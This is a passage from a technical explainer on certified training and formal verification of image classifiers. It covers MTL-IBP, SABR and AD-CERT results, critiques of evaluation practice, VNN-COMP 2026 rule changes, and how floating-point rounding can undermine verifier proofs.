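The advantage of interval bounds depends on the norm and the radius. Zhu and colleagues describe it for large $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and note that intervals work poorly for $\ell_2$ balls on convolutional networks. Linear bounds remain a reasonable choice in that case.

### Certified training in 2026

Current methods lose less accuracy by combining interval bounds with adversarial examples. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval loss, which is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and the loss under attack, which is a lower bound. SABR places a small box around an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for that box. Neither training loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss, so the guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the network after training.

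AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, trains a network to reproduce the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher network. The teacher sees unaltered images, while the new network must match its predictions even when given adversarial examples. The method adds an interval loss to keep the new network certifiable.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and then certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves safe. The last column comes from networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP and supplied to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

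| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Intervals alone | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT | MTL-IBP, competition network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26% | 99.18 / 98.37% | 99.25 / 98.53% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80% | 98.74 / 93.90% | 98.85 / 93.98% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99% | 78.82 / 64.41% | 79.21 / 65.08% | 83.54 / 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 57.19 / 35.49% |
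| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82% | 35.97 / 27.73% | 40.06 / 28.19% | 41.21 / 27.81% |

On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the uncertified share has fallen from Wong and Kolter's 5.82% to 1.47%. The newer network is larger and Melis and colleagues certified it with α,β-CROWN, so better training explains only part of the drop. Colour images remain much harder. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, none of the ReLU networks in the table reaches 36% certified accuracy, while SortNet, an architecture whose output never changes faster than its input, reaches 40.39%.

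Certified training is still necessary because a network that resists strong attacks can be hard to certify. In AD-CERT, the teacher network for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$ resisted a strong attack on 72.41% of images, but α,β-CROWN could not certify it on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained from this teacher resisted the attack on 68.39% of images and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

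Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that earlier comparisons exaggerated progress. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report results for only one choice of settings. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods thoroughly and compared the whole range of trade-offs, the older methods improved considerably. At $\varepsilon=8/255$ on CIFAR-10, plain interval training still gave some of the best trade-offs, so they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also found that the common practice of tuning on test images inflates results. Networks tuned on separate images did worse in every comparison.

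Verification now limits the certified accuracy that certified training can achieve. Of the 60,000 checks on the six networks that Kaulen supplied to the competition, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for $\varepsilon=2/255$ had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with another 14.33% of checks undecided. The regular network in the table reached 66.04%, with 6.58% undecided, so the wider network may be more robust.

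Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP networks for this radius. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared. They recommend developing training methods that produce networks that take little computation to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

### Rounding error

All these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of their calculations. Suppose a bound is the sum $-16{,}777{,}216-1+16{,}777{,}216+0.5$, which equals $-0.5$. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent $-16{,}777{,}217$ and rounds it to $-16{,}777{,}216$. Adding from left to right then gives $+0.5$, so the verifier certifies a prediction without a valid proof.

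Numbers in real networks are rarely so extreme. Small errors matter only when a bound is close to zero, which happens in the search for a certified radius.

DeepZ guards against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding outward. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, PyRAT also guarantees floating-point soundness, but only on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which makes errors much smaller but doesn't rule them out. The network's own scores also contain rounding errors, which can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not cover every implementation.

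The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of these problems. It had accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Now a counterexample refutes a proof only if its input meets the constraints exactly and a fixed reference program confirms the forbidden output. If the output misses by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

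The SoundnessBench benchmark tests verifiers more directly. Some of its instances contain planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so any proof a verifier reports for one of them must be wrong. The cause could be either a programming mistake or rounding.

In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that others can check, and the fast bounds suit this well. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, a verifier could output its pre-activation bounds and lower slopes as fractions, and a separate program could repeat the backward passes in exact arithmetic. The program would not need to check how the verifier chose the slopes, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.
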